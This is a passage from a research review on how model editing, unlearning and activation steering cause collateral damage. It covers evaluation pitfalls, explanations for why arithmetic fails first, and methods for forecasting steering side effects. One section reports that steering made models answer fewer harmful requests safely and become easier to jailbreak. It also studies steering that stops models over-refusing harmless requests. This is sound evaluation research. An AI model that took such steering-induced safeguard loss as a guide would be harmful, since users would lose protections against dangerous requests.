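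Ko and colleagues trained another model to write harmless questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept those that produced gibberish. When they ran the RMU model on a varied selection of these questions, 98.7% of its answers got the lowest grade. This shows that a search can find such questions, but because they were selected for causing failures, the figure doesn't estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

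*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the idea to models that also process images. It takes patterns from the answers a model should forget, such as "fill A with B", and builds harmless tasks around them. It measures refusals separately from answer quality, which helps distinguish a model that has become too cautious from one that has become incoherent.

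Asking questions one at a time can hide another kind of damage. The survey of unlearning by Ren and colleagues describes models that failed to answer a question they should still have been able to answer when the same prompt also contained a question from the forget set. Most tests present the two kinds of question separately and would miss this.

### Averages and perplexity

An average can hide severe damage to one ability. Suppose an edit lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 25% on one of MMLU's 57 subjects and doesn't affect the others. If every subject has the same number of questions, the overall score falls by 55/57 of a point, or about one point. Ko and colleagues measured roughly that drop after RMU. The six-benchmark average in DUSK also hid a halved GSM8K score.

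Averages can also be noisier than they look. Wang and colleagues measure reasoning ability by the unweighted average of AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, which gives AIME's 30 problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH-500. For the intact 8B model, this average has a standard error of about 3.1 points, and AIME accounts for more than 80% of the variance. Ordinary RMU lowered the average by 3.3 points, which could easily be noise. The result is much clearer when MATH-500 is reported separately.

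Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one token in every thousand is the result of a calculation, and an edit lowers the probability of the right result from 90% to 10%. The loss on that token rises by log 9, or about 2.2, so the average loss rises by 0.0022. A perplexity of 10 would then become 10.02, even though the model had lost most of its ability to calculate.

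Perplexity can also miss damage from real edits. OLMo-2 7B had almost the same perplexity after the curvature edit as after BalancedSubnet, but the curvature edit lowered its GSM8K score much more.

### Locality scores and supplied answers

Studies of model editing often measure side effects with a locality score, which is based on questions unrelated to the edit. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces QAEdit, a benchmark built from three existing question sets. One of its edits is about whom Grete Stern married, and the matching locality question is about when the clock tower in London was built. A correct answer shows that the model has kept one unrelated fact, but not whether it can still do arithmetic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that locality scores are too narrow to capture all the side effects of editing.

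A locality score can also start too low to reveal a loss. Kolbeinsson and colleagues use a strict version that measures how well the model answers random questions outside the edited set. When they combined edits with light compression, these scores were only 3% to 15%, even in the better order. The questions were probably too hard for the unedited model as well, in which case the scores had little room to fall.

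The way researchers score answers can also hide failures. In many editing studies, the model predicts each token of an answer after seeing the correct tokens before it, a practice called teacher forcing. The researchers also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues compared this with a more realistic test, in which the model writes freely until it stops and another model judges the result.

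Success rates in the older tests were around 96%. In the realistic test, six methods corrected Llama-2-7B-chat's mistakes only 38.5% of the time on average, even though each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. GRACE, which adds new parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged, fell from 98% to 1%, mainly because the model gave the right answer and then added something false. The two tests also differed in their prompts and in how strictly they judged partial answers, but teacher forcing and the cut-off caused most of the inflation in the older scores.

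These figures measure whether an edit worked, but teacher forcing would hide collateral damage in the same way. Suppose each correct answer has four tokens, and damage lowers the model's chance of predicting each token, given the correct tokens before it, from 99% to 80%. With teacher forcing, the score falls by 19 points. When the model has to produce all four tokens itself, its score falls from 0.99⁴ ≈ 96% to 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%, a loss of 55 points.

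### Can MMLU stand in for more specific tests?

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested 417 combinations of model editing, unlearning and compression, mostly on Llama-3-8B, and applied each pair in both orders.

One combination paired MEMIT with Wanda, which removed 25% of the model's individual weights. To the nearest point, the MMLU score was the same whichever method was applied first. But edit success differed by 24 points, which implies about 95% in the better order and 71% in the worse one. Another combination paired LoRA, which edits a model by training a small addition to its weights, with the compression method GPTQ. The order changed edit success by 37 points and MMLU by only one.

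Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that MMLU is not enough to judge combinations such as editing a model and then compressing it. If compression erases the edited facts, that is collateral damage for the developer, but MMLU would not reveal it.

MMLU did detect some failures. When edits made by ordinary fine-tuning were combined with unlearning by gradient ascent plus retain training, the order of the two changed edit success by 67 points and MMLU by 18. A large fall in MMLU is therefore good evidence of damage, but a stable score is only weak evidence that an edit was safe. The study did not test arithmetic, commonsense or long reasoning, so it doesn't show which tests would be sufficient.

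### Testing the specificity of steering

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) proposes dividing the side effects of steering into three parts and testing each one. A steering method has general specificity if the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. It has control specificity if the model keeps behaviour closely related to the target, and robust specificity if that related behaviour also survives unusual or adversarial prompts. Each measure is the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's.

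Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included a test of fluency or general performance, but only two included a test of related behaviour, and none included a test of robustness.

In their own experiment, they tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour they wanted to preserve was refusing dangerous requests. They tested five steering methods on four models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters.

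General tests could miss a loss of safety. When Goyal and Daumé steered Llama-3.2-3B with a difference of means, its perplexity improved from 3.92 to 3.84, and its scores on MMLU and GSM8K each rose by a point. But the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 95% to 87%. All five methods in the study also made all four models more vulnerable to prompts designed to get around their safeguards.

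Perplexity did rise when the damage was severe. One method, which trains the steering vector directly on the desired answers, raised Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity from 3.8 to 16.0. The model's MMLU score fell from 62% to 33% and its GSM8K score from 19% to 2%.

Goyal and Daumé report that no other combination of method and model significantly harmed general abilities. But they used only 500 questions per test, so a loss may be real and large enough to matter without being statistically significant. With a difference of means, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell by 7 points, nearly a quarter of its margin above chance. Their general tests also covered only MMLU, GSM8K and fluency, so they could not have detected a loss of commonsense or closed-book recall.

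### Controls that shape the edit

A control task becomes less informative once researchers use it to make or choose the edit. TruthfulQA scores rose with three of the four methods that Ko and colleagues tested, probably because the retain set for those three consisted of TruthfulQA questions. The scores show that the models kept what they were trained on during the edit, but they don't show whether other abilities survived.

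The same problem can arise without any training on the control. Goyal and Daumé chose the strength and position of each steering vector by how well the model separated harmless requests from harmful ones on validation prompts. They then measured control specificity on similar prompts. The settings may therefore have suited those prompts unusually well, which could be one reason refusals held up better on them than on adversarial prompts.

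Retain sets can make a method look safer than it would be in use. Ren and colleagues point out in their survey that models keep more of their ability when the retain set resembles the forget set, and that some benchmarks supply an unusually close match. Developers can't know in advance what data people will ask them to delete, so they may not have such a match.

Adding every known failure to the retain set doesn't solve the problem either. Ko and colleagues tried this with LLMU over three rounds, each time adding questions that had exposed damage in the previous round. The share of nearby questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2% and 27.6%, even though the retain set contained 100 of the 161 nearby questions throughout. In every round, their search also found new questions, and 87% to 95% of the answers to these got the lowest grade.

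### Does mathematical data protect reasoning in general?

R²MU uses mathematics data to protect reasoning, and two of its three reasoning tests are mathematical. Wang and colleagues also used MATH-500 to compare weights for those data. Raising the weight from 0.25 to 1 increased the 8B model's MATH-500 score from 40.0% to 84.2%, and they judged 1 to be the best setting. The high MATH-500 score is therefore weak evidence that the model can still reason about other subjects.

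GPQA Diamond is better evidence because its questions are about science. The 8B model scored 0% without the mathematics data and 40.4% with it. Much of this gain must come from the model giving usable answers again, which doesn't show that its reasoning improved.

Comparing R²MU with ordinary RMU largely avoids that problem. On GPQA Diamond, the 14B model scored 48.0% with R²MU and 40.5% with ordinary RMU, and the 8B model scored 40.4% and 36.0%. Both differences favour the mathematics data, but the larger one is 15 questions, or about one and a half standard errors. On MMLU, R²MU did not beat ordinary RMU by more than half a point on either model. The mathematics data seem to protect mathematical ability and the ability to write a coherent chain of reasoning. They may also help with scientific reasoning, but they did not restore the lost knowledge.

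There is some evidence that R²MU doesn't always protect reasoning. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied it to two image-and-text models to make them forget profiles of people. They report that it severely damaged reasoning and that the models often repeated words such as "wait". But they were comparing R²MU with their own method, and they changed the models, the forget set and the tests all at once.

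A more direct experiment would be to run the same unlearning method with two retain sets of equal size, one of mathematical reasoning and the other of, say, legal reasoning, and then test both models on mathematics, law and logic puzzles. If the mathematics data protect reasoning in general, they should help almost as much on law and logic puzzles as on mathematics.

### Comparison with a random edit

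Suppose an edit lowers a model's GSM8K score more than its TriviaQA score. The edit may have removed something that arithmetic depends on, or arithmetic may be more easily damaged by any disturbance of that size. Wang and Bagci found that tasks failed in nearly the same order under several kinds of random damage, so the second explanation is a serious possibility.

A random edit of equal size helps to tell these apart. If the real edit adds a matrix ΔW to the weights, the researcher generates a random matrix R of the same rank, scales it so that ‖R‖ = ‖ΔW‖, and adds it to the same layer of a fresh copy of the model. Then

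specific damage = loss after the real edit − loss after the random edit

For steering, the equivalent control is a random direction of the same length. One random draw may be unusually harmful or harmless, so the researcher should average over several. Edits of the same size can still disturb the model by different amounts, because the activations may naturally vary little along a random direction, as may have happened in the LEACE experiment, so it is worth checking that both edits change the activations by a similar amount.

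Ren and colleagues' survey cites an experiment in which unlearning worked equally well whether researchers changed the parts of the network thought to store the target knowledge or parts chosen at random. This result concerns the success of unlearning, not its side effects. But without the random comparison, the targeted version's success would have looked like evidence that the researchers had found where the knowledge was stored.

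### A minimal set of controls

The following checks would catch most of the problems above. Nearly all of them use existing tests.

| Control | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions with written answers, including rare facts | Loss of stored facts, or of access to them |
| The same questions with a passage in the prompt | Loss of the ability to read and answer, which can look like lost knowledge |
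| The same questions with answer options | Knowledge that the model can recognize but no longer produce |
| Bare sums and word problems | Errors in calculation, as distinct from errors in planning |
| A commonsense test | A loss that tests of knowledge and arithmetic would miss |
| Long reasoning in mathematics and in another subject | The breakdown of long answers, and protection that covers only mathematics |
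| Harmless questions close to the target, with written answers | Damage to nearby knowledge |
| A count of empty, garbled and refused replies | Failure to answer, which can look like a loss of ability |
| Several random edits of equal size | Abilities that suffer from any disturbance |
| Success at the intended change, with the model writing freely | Edits that look safe because they did very little |

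Researchers should report each score separately and avoid using the test questions in the retain set or to choose settings. They should also check that the unedited model scores well above the floor on every test.

Control tasks must be large enough to detect small losses, because these add up when a developer edits a model repeatedly. Ren and colleagues calculate that a model that loses 3% of its performance with each unlearning request would lose about 45% after 20 requests. If the model initially scores 60%, the first loss is only 1.8 points.

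Suppose an edit switches 10% of the model's answers between right and wrong. If the researcher compares the original and edited models question by question, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.1/n), where n is the number of questions. That is 3.2 points for 100 questions and 1.4 for 500. For a loss of 1.8 points to be twice the standard error, the test would need about 1,200 questions. With AIME's 30 problems, the standard error is 5.8 points, so a single year's test can reveal a collapse in long reasoning but not a small decline.

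## Why would one capability fail before another?

An edit might damage some abilities more than others for four plausible reasons. Errors may accumulate over long answers, some abilities may depend on a few vulnerable components, the edit may overlap with one ability more than another, or it may push activations outside their usual range. None of these explains all the results. For example, longer answers give damage more chances to show, but arithmetic can also fail in a single step.

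### Errors accumulate over long answers

A multiple-choice question needs one correct step, while a worked solution may need hundreds. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the basic calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all t steps right with probability

pᵗ

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 20-step answer without error 67% of the time and a 200-step answer only 2% of the time. The longest answer it completes at least half the time has about ln 0.5 ÷ ln p steps, where p is the reliability per step. That is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 34 at 98%, so an edit that lowers reliability from 99% to 98% halves the length of task the model can complete but would hardly change a multiple-choice score.

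The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. If these assumptions held, answer length would decide the order in which capabilities fail, and the subject wouldn't matter.

Sinha and colleagues found that the first two assumptions fail. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or recalled facts. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but after 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, so errors can compound faster than pᵗ. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

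Errors may also accumulate more slowly than the formula implies. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an estimate that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context or general knowledge, while grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest. A 200-token answer would then have about 18 tokens that are hard to get right. If each of those were 98% reliable and the others were always right, the whole answer would be correct about 70% of the time.

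### Does length explain the order?

Pruning studies give this explanation some support. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) describes a pruned version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct that did about as well as the original on multiple-choice tests but failed when it had to write. Small deviations in the first tokens persisted and spread to later ones, and the text could collapse within a few tokens.

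That comparison used different questions for the two formats, but Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the same questions for both in *The Benchmark Illusion*. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it on 200 factual questions in each of several languages. The next table shows the average share of accuracy lost in each format, adjusted for the different starting scores.

| Format | Model sees the options | Model writes the answer | Loss |
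|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | no | yes | 21% |
| Open question with options listed | yes | yes | 10% |
| Options scored by probability | yes | no | 5% |

Listing the options halved the loss, even though the model wrote its answer in both of the first two formats and the correct answer was the same length in each. Most of the gap between open questions and multiple choice therefore came from having to find the answer unaided, not from having to write it. The pruned model often still came close to producing the answer. On questions it could now answer only by picking an option, it typically ranked the correct first token third or fourth. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten random samples fell only slightly, from 57.0% to 56.3%. But these answers were only a few words long, so the experiment can't show what happens over hundreds of steps.

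Results from reasoning models are harder to reconcile with error accumulation. After ordinary RMU, the 8B model's MATH-500 score stayed at 86% while its MMLU score fell by 7 points. If a typical MATH-500 solution took 200 steps, even a loss of 0.02 percentage points of reliability per step would have lowered that score by about 3 points. The edit can't have made every step less reliable by the same amount, because the model lost a quarter of its margin above chance on MMLU, which needs only one step.

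One possible reply is that reasoning models catch their own mistakes, so a long answer gives them more chances to recover. Wang and colleagues tested a version of RMU that also discourages words such as "wait", which often signal rechecking. Compared with ordinary RMU, this version lowered MATH-500 scores from 86.4% to 80.0% in the 8B model and from 72.9% to 66.6% in the 14B model, while MMLU scores rose slightly. This fits the idea that rechecking helps models recover in long answers, although discouraging those words may have disrupted the reasoning in other ways. Rechecking also doesn't explain why the 8B model lost accuracy on MMLU in the first place.

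The curvature edit can harm arithmetic while leaving some multi-step reasoning intact. After the edit, OLMo got only the last addition wrong in the sheep problem, and it also did worse on bare two-digit sums. But on puzzles where the model must follow a chain of claims about who is lying, Merullo and colleagues measured 82.4% accuracy before the edit and 82.8% after it.

Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time and also found that the ability to write at length and the ability to calculate can fail separately. Scores on arithmetic word problems could drop sharply while the text stayed fluent. When they removed layer 24 from a Mistral model, it rambled on after giving a valid response, but its scores did not drop.

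Having more steps can still magnify a loss that has another cause. The curvature edit left OLMo with 66% of its original GSM8K score. If a typical problem takes four calculations, making each one 10% less reliable would be enough to produce that drop, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66.

### How do models do arithmetic?

An ability may also be fragile because it depends on a few components that no others can replace. If arithmetic depends on such components, damaging them should break short sums as well as long word problems, while equal damage elsewhere should have little effect.

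Recent research supports this for arithmetic. According to studies reviewed in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), a model first works out which operation a word problem needs and then carries it out. Attention brings the numbers to the last token of the prompt, and MLP neurons in the middle and later layers produce the answer. These neurons seem to use what researchers call a "bag of heuristics" rather than the method children learn at school. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, and many of them together produce the answer. For 47 + 38, one neuron might respond to results between 80 and 90, and another to results that end in 5. Together they would favour 85.

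*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) offers a more geometric account. If a model represents numbers as angles, like the hours on a clock face, it can add two numbers by adding their angles. Both accounts could be partly right, since a neuron that responds to every tenth number also responds to a position on a circle.

Naganna and colleagues looked for the neurons that matter for arithmetic in three Llama models. They posed the same calculations as bare sums, word problems and Python code, always with a single-token answer. For each format, they replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its value from a different problem and ranked the neurons by how much this hurt the model's ability to give the right answer. The rankings for the three formats overlapped most when the researchers kept the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, out of 14,336 in Llama-3-8B.

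They then took the neurons that all three lists shared and replaced their activations with average values. Performance on arithmetic dropped quickly, whereas doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. In another test, they kept all the attention heads and the first 16 layers, but in each later layer kept only the neurons shared by the top 100 to 500 on the lists. The model still did addition and subtraction almost as well as before. So a small set of neurons carries out the last stage of the calculation, but it relies on a much larger network for its inputs.

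An edit could therefore break arithmetic without touching these neurons. Naganna and colleagues studied problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not as a bare arithmetic expression. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. The copied activations may already have contained the answer, so this doesn't prove that the neurons could have calculated it, but it does show that the rest of the model could still use the correct activations.

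Some components that seem to carry the answer aren't needed to produce it. In an arithmetic circuit described in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), switching off the MLP in layer 20 cut accuracy from 100% to 74%. The MLP in layer 31 gave the strongest sign of the answer but was not necessary.

### Can researchers remove mathematics alone?

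Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, tried to remove mathematical ability from five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activations it receives. They listed the highest-scoring weights in each layer for GSM8K problems, removed any that also scored highly on a reading or general knowledge test, and set those left on the list to zero.

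In a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, removing under 2% of the weights this way eliminated nearly all the model's ability to solve GSM8K problems. Scores on reading and general knowledge fell about as much as they did after removing the same number of random weights. Scores on commonsense tests, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, mostly held up too.

This evidence that mathematics depends on specialized parts of the model is weaker than it looks, because GSM8K required written reasoning while the reading and knowledge tests were multiple choice. After the edit, the model's answer to a sample GSM8K problem was incoherent, so it may have lost the ability to write out a solution as well as the ability to calculate. But Christ and colleagues also report losses on MathQA, and answer length would not explain those because the test is multiple choice.

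The weights tied to math were spread almost evenly through the model, which seems to conflict with the finding that arithmetic neurons are in later layers. They were spread evenly partly because Christ and colleagues took the same share of top weights from every layer. Solving a GSM8K problem also involves reading and planning, which probably use earlier layers.

An edited model can write fluently and still make arithmetic errors, and Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, suggest why. In five models, they identified the 2.5% of connections between components that mattered most for each of ten tasks. They then tested whether one task's connections could support another task by replacing the signals on all other connections with signals from a prompt that had a different answer. The connections for arithmetic and grammar generally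 could not support each other's tasks.

The connections the model used seemed to depend more on the task than on the wording. It used similar connections to solve 2 × 1 + 3 in digits and in words, but largely different ones to spell out the expression without solving it. Kisako and colleagues caution that a few important connections may serve several tasks, so damaging those could harm both language and arithmetic.

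None of these studies compares arithmetic with closed-book recall. Arithmetic's reliance on a small set of components can explain why it fails first only if recall and commonsense reasoning depend on more components or have better backups. That may be true of commonsense reasoning, since everyday scenes offer many clues to the right ending. It is less clear for recall, because the tracing experiments on GPT-2 XL also linked individual facts to particular places in the network.

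### The edit overlaps with the ability

A third possibility is that the order depends on what the edit changes. Two capabilities may share layers, or their activations may point in similar directions, so an edit aimed at one also disturbs the other. If so, edits with different targets should break capabilities in different orders.

Much of the evidence from erasure and unlearning fits this explanation, since these edits usually damage knowledge close to the target more than distant knowledge. Overlap could also explain why RMU on biology articles lowered the 8B reasoning model's score on MMLU, which includes biology, but harmed its mathematics only when the forget set also contained written reasoning.

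Merullo and colleagues measured overlap directly for the curvature edit, which removes directions that matter little on average. They compared how strongly the activations for different tasks pointed along those directions. In the edited layers, the overlap was about 1.6 times as strong for memorized text as for questions from OpenBookQA, a science test on which the model's score barely fell. Two-digit sums were closer to memorized text than to OpenBookQA on this measure, and the edit made the model worse at them. This match between overlap and damage covers only a few tasks, and the researchers made the comparison after they had the test scores.

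If overlap causes damage, avoiding it should reduce the damage. Li and colleagues tested a form of this with steering that makes image-and-text models forget people. They collected pairs of answers to the same question, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without, and found the main directions in which the activations differed. They removed those directions from the steering vector. The steered models kept more of their reasoning ability than models edited with existing unlearning methods. However, the system also skips steering when a prompt's activations lie mostly along the reasoning directions, so the improvement could come from steering less often.

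Overlap gives no reason to expect abilities to fail in the same order each time under random damage, which has no target. Yet Wang and Bagci found nearly the same order within each model under different kinds of random damage, so some abilities must be more sensitive to disturbance in general. Overlap may explain departures from that order, such as the difference between the curvature edit and BalancedSubnet on the same OLMo model.

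### Activations leave their usual range

Training prepares each layer for the activations that earlier layers normally produce. A strong edit can produce very different activations, and then every ability may fail, whatever the edit was meant to change. If this explanation is right, abilities should fail in a particular order when edits are weak, because some tolerate more error than others, but in no particular order when edits are strong.

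This could happen through the rescaling inside a transformer. Suppose a steering vector is perpendicular to an activation and s times as long. When the two are added and the model rescales the sum to the activation's original length, the original signal shrinks to 1/√(1 + s²) of its former size. That is 71% if the two are equally long, 32% if the steering vector is three times as long, and 10% if it is ten times as long. Every signal in the activation shrinks by the same factor, including those for facts, arithmetic and grammar.

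As predicted, Llama-2-7B's scores differed widely between abilities after 50 ROME edits and hardly at all after 100. But a collapse under heavy editing is weak evidence for this explanation, because any edit that damages a model enough will reduce all its scores to their minimum.

Extreme activations along one direction don't always make every capability fail. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty, many activations moved far outside their usual range and the MMLU score fell, but the writing stayed coherent. The related manifold hypothesis holds that edits do less harm when they keep activations close to natural ones. So far, the support for it comes from classifiers rather than from tests of what an edited model can do.

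### A comparison from ordinary fine-tuning

Arithmetic word problems can also fail first when nobody edits a model's internals. In *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds*, Mai (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B by training a small addition to its weights on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies.

| Test | Before | After | Retention, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
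| GSM8K | 33.5% | 3.7% | 11% |
| MMLU, computer science only | 47.0% | 34.0% | 41% |
| HellaSwag | 60.8% | 61.2% | 101% |

Mai did not try to remove any knowledge or change any particular representation, yet performance on arithmetic word problems collapsed while commonsense performance held up. This suggests that the pattern is not limited to internal edits, and that arithmetic word problems may be sensitive to many kinds of weight change. The loss in computer science is less certain, because that test has only 100 questions and the score fell by about two standard errors.

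The fine-tuned model may still be able to calculate but have stopped working through problems step by step. Many Alpaca replies are short, and training on them could teach a model to answer without showing its steps. The format of the final answer was not the main cause of the low scores, since a strict scorer gave the model 3.1% and a lenient one 3.7%.

The starting GSM8K score of 33.5% also looks high for such a small model with no instruction training. If the score is from the instruction-trained version of Llama, much of the apparent fall would come from comparing two different models. Repeating the experiment with several models and training sets would settle this.

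### An experiment to separate the explanations

An extension of Wen and colleagues' experiment could separate the four explanations. A researcher would collect simple sums, well-known facts and commonsense questions that the intact model almost always answers correctly. To vary the length of the answer without changing its subject, the researcher would have the edited model answer each question alone and then in groups of 20. A group would count as correct only if all 20 answers were right.

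If errors simply accumulate, the score on groups should be close to the single-question score raised to the 20th power. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy on single sums from 99.5% to 98% and leaves single facts at 99.5%. Groups of sums would then fall from 90% to 67%, while groups of facts would stay at 90%. The longer answers would magnify the damage, but the difference between sums and facts would already be present on single questions.

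The researcher should also repeat the grouped test, correcting the model's earlier mistakes before it continues, much as Sinha and colleagues did. If the model does better with a corrected history, its own errors were causing more errors. If it still does worse on the 20th question than on the first, the length of the text is also hurting its performance.

The researcher should test at least two edits with different targets, such as biology and sports, each at several strengths. The researcher would match them by adjusting each edit until it removes the same share of its target. Each edit would also need a random counterpart that changes the activations by the same amount. The four explanations then predict different results.

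| Explanation | Single questions | Groups of 20 | Other edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors accumulate | all subjects decline equally | all subjects decline much more, and equally | the order depends on length, whatever the target |
| Narrow machinery | sums decline sharply if the edit disturbs the arithmetic neurons | sums decline further | similar damage elsewhere has little effect on sums |
| Overlap | subjects close to the target decline most | the same subjects decline further | the order changes with the target |
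| Unusual activations | subjects with the least room for error decline first | the same subjects decline further | random edits do as much harm, and the order disappears at high strength |

The single-question tests would have to be large. A fall in accuracy from 99.5% to 98% is about three standard errors on 1,000 questions but less than one on 100. A small test could miss the loss on single sums, and when the groups of 20 failed, the researcher would wrongly blame the length of the answers.

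## Can the damage be predicted before the edit is made?

Researchers can predict some collateral damage before making an edit, but only roughly. In steering, how much a behaviour changes depends mainly on the behaviour itself. In unlearning, the best predictor of damage is how closely the tested knowledge resembles the forget set. If the steering pattern held for every kind of edit, some abilities would be fragile whatever the target, whereas if the unlearning pattern did, the order of failure would change with the target.

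Imagine a table with a row for each edit, a column for each ability and a loss in each cell. The simplest rule that could fill it is

loss = strength of the edit × fragility of the ability

Suppose the loss in an ability equals its fragility times the strength of the edit, and that arithmetic has a fragility of 3 and recall a fragility of 1. An edit of strength 2 then lowers arithmetic by 6 points and recall by 2, and an edit of strength 5 lowers them by 15 and 5. Under this rule, arithmetic always falls further than recall. The rule would fail if an edit aimed at geography lowered recall by 10 points and arithmetic by 3, because the loss would then depend on how the edit relates to each ability.

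### Steering 67 behaviours in turn

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports such a table, measured for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours include showing empathy, using analogies, asking clarifying questions and refusing borderline requests.

For each of 67 behaviours, the study built a steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and found the range of strengths at which the model still wrote coherently. It then steered at five strengths within that range and sampled four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength. The prompts included vague requests, broken code and messages from angry customers. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4. Each cell of the table is the slope of one behaviour's score against the strength of steering towards another.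 Between 47 and 52 of the vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, and the analysis of side effects uses only those.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant link, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Among the significant links, the median change in the judge's score was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. In a small control experiment, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so a general disturbance of the model can't explain most of these effects.

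One pattern, which runs from elaboration to terseness, accounts for about 64% of the variance in the table. Steering that makes a model show more initiative also tends to make it give more examples and explain the basics first, and to make its answers less brief and punchy. Each entry in the pattern is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, as in the rule above, except that the numbers can be negative. But roughly half of the significant links stay much the same when the pattern is removed, so it doesn't describe every side effect.

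### Does the affected behaviour matter most?

Ong and colleagues also calculated what explains the size of a side effect, regardless of its direction. The affected behaviour alone explains 34% to 49% of the variation, depending on the model, and the steered behaviour alone explains 5% to 15%. Together they explain about half. The rest comes from noise and from anything specific to a pair of behaviours.

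This is evidence that some behaviours are easier to disturb than others, but part of the difference may come from the scale. If nearly every answer already scores 1 for humour, steering can't lower those scores further. The same problem affects benchmarks where the intact model scores close to chance.

The study also used a judge model to score 67 behaviours, rather than benchmarks to test abilities. None of the behaviours is closed-book recall or arithmetic, and a model can become terser without forgetting anything. The judge's scores agreed closely with a second model's, but when one of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, agreement reached the study's threshold for only four. Because the researchers excluded steering strengths that garbled the text, the results provide little evidence about which abilities survive severe steering.

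### Similar directions can have different effects

Similarity between steering vectors was only a weak predictor of side effects in a study by Ong and colleagues. If the vectors for two behaviours point in similar directions, steering towards one should increase the other. But plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained at most 23%.

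One reason cosine similarity between steering vectors can't reliably predict side effects is that the effect of steering one behavior on another can differ from the effect in reverse. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so for these pairs it must give the wrong sign for one of the two effects.

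Raj (2026) reached a similar result in *How Far Can You Steer?*, using seven behaviours and four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Across 1,176 measurements, similarity had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect that steering one behaviour had on another, but only 0.04 with the size of that effect.

Similarity may predict damage better in narrower cases. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that a steering vector's similarity to the model's refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected safety in five of six models. However, Ong and colleagues found no positive link between that similarity and judged refusals.

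### Following a vector through the layers

Ong and colleagues improved on cosine similarity by estimating what happens to a steering vector as it passes through the model. Their forecast uses only unsteered answers, between 1,288 and 2,039 for each model. For each answer, they recorded the judge's scores and the activations at both the layer where they planned to steer (layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B) and one a few layers later (layer 20).

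They first trained a probe for each behaviour, a linear formula that estimates the judge's score from the later activation. The probe's coefficients form a vector r. They then fitted a matrix W, called the propagation map, which estimates the later activation from the earlier one. If vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i, then Wvᵢ estimates what it has become by the later layer. The forecast for its effect on behaviour j is

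forecast = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

A positive number means that steering should strengthen behaviour j, and a negative one means that it should weaken it.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the predicted side effect changes depending on which trait is steered. The steering vectors are (1, 0) for thoroughness and (0.6, 0.8) for caution, and the map doubles the second number of any vector. The probes are (1, −1) for thoroughness and (0.5, 1) for caution. Steering towards thoroughness gives (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 0.5, so caution should rise. Steering towards caution gives (0.6, 1.6) · (1, −1) = −1, so thoroughness should fall. The cosine similarity between the steering vectors is 0.6 whichever trait is steered.

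To test the method, the researchers hid the measured side effects of one behaviour at a time and forecast them. They limited the main test to affected behaviours that the probes could recognize reliably in ordinary text. For a new steering vector, the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect forecast would have reached a correlation of only 0.83 to 0.91.

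In the 10% of cases where the map predicted the largest effects, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75% of the cases it flagged, so the map's lead over it could be noise. The map's clearer advantages are that it ranks side effects better and covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

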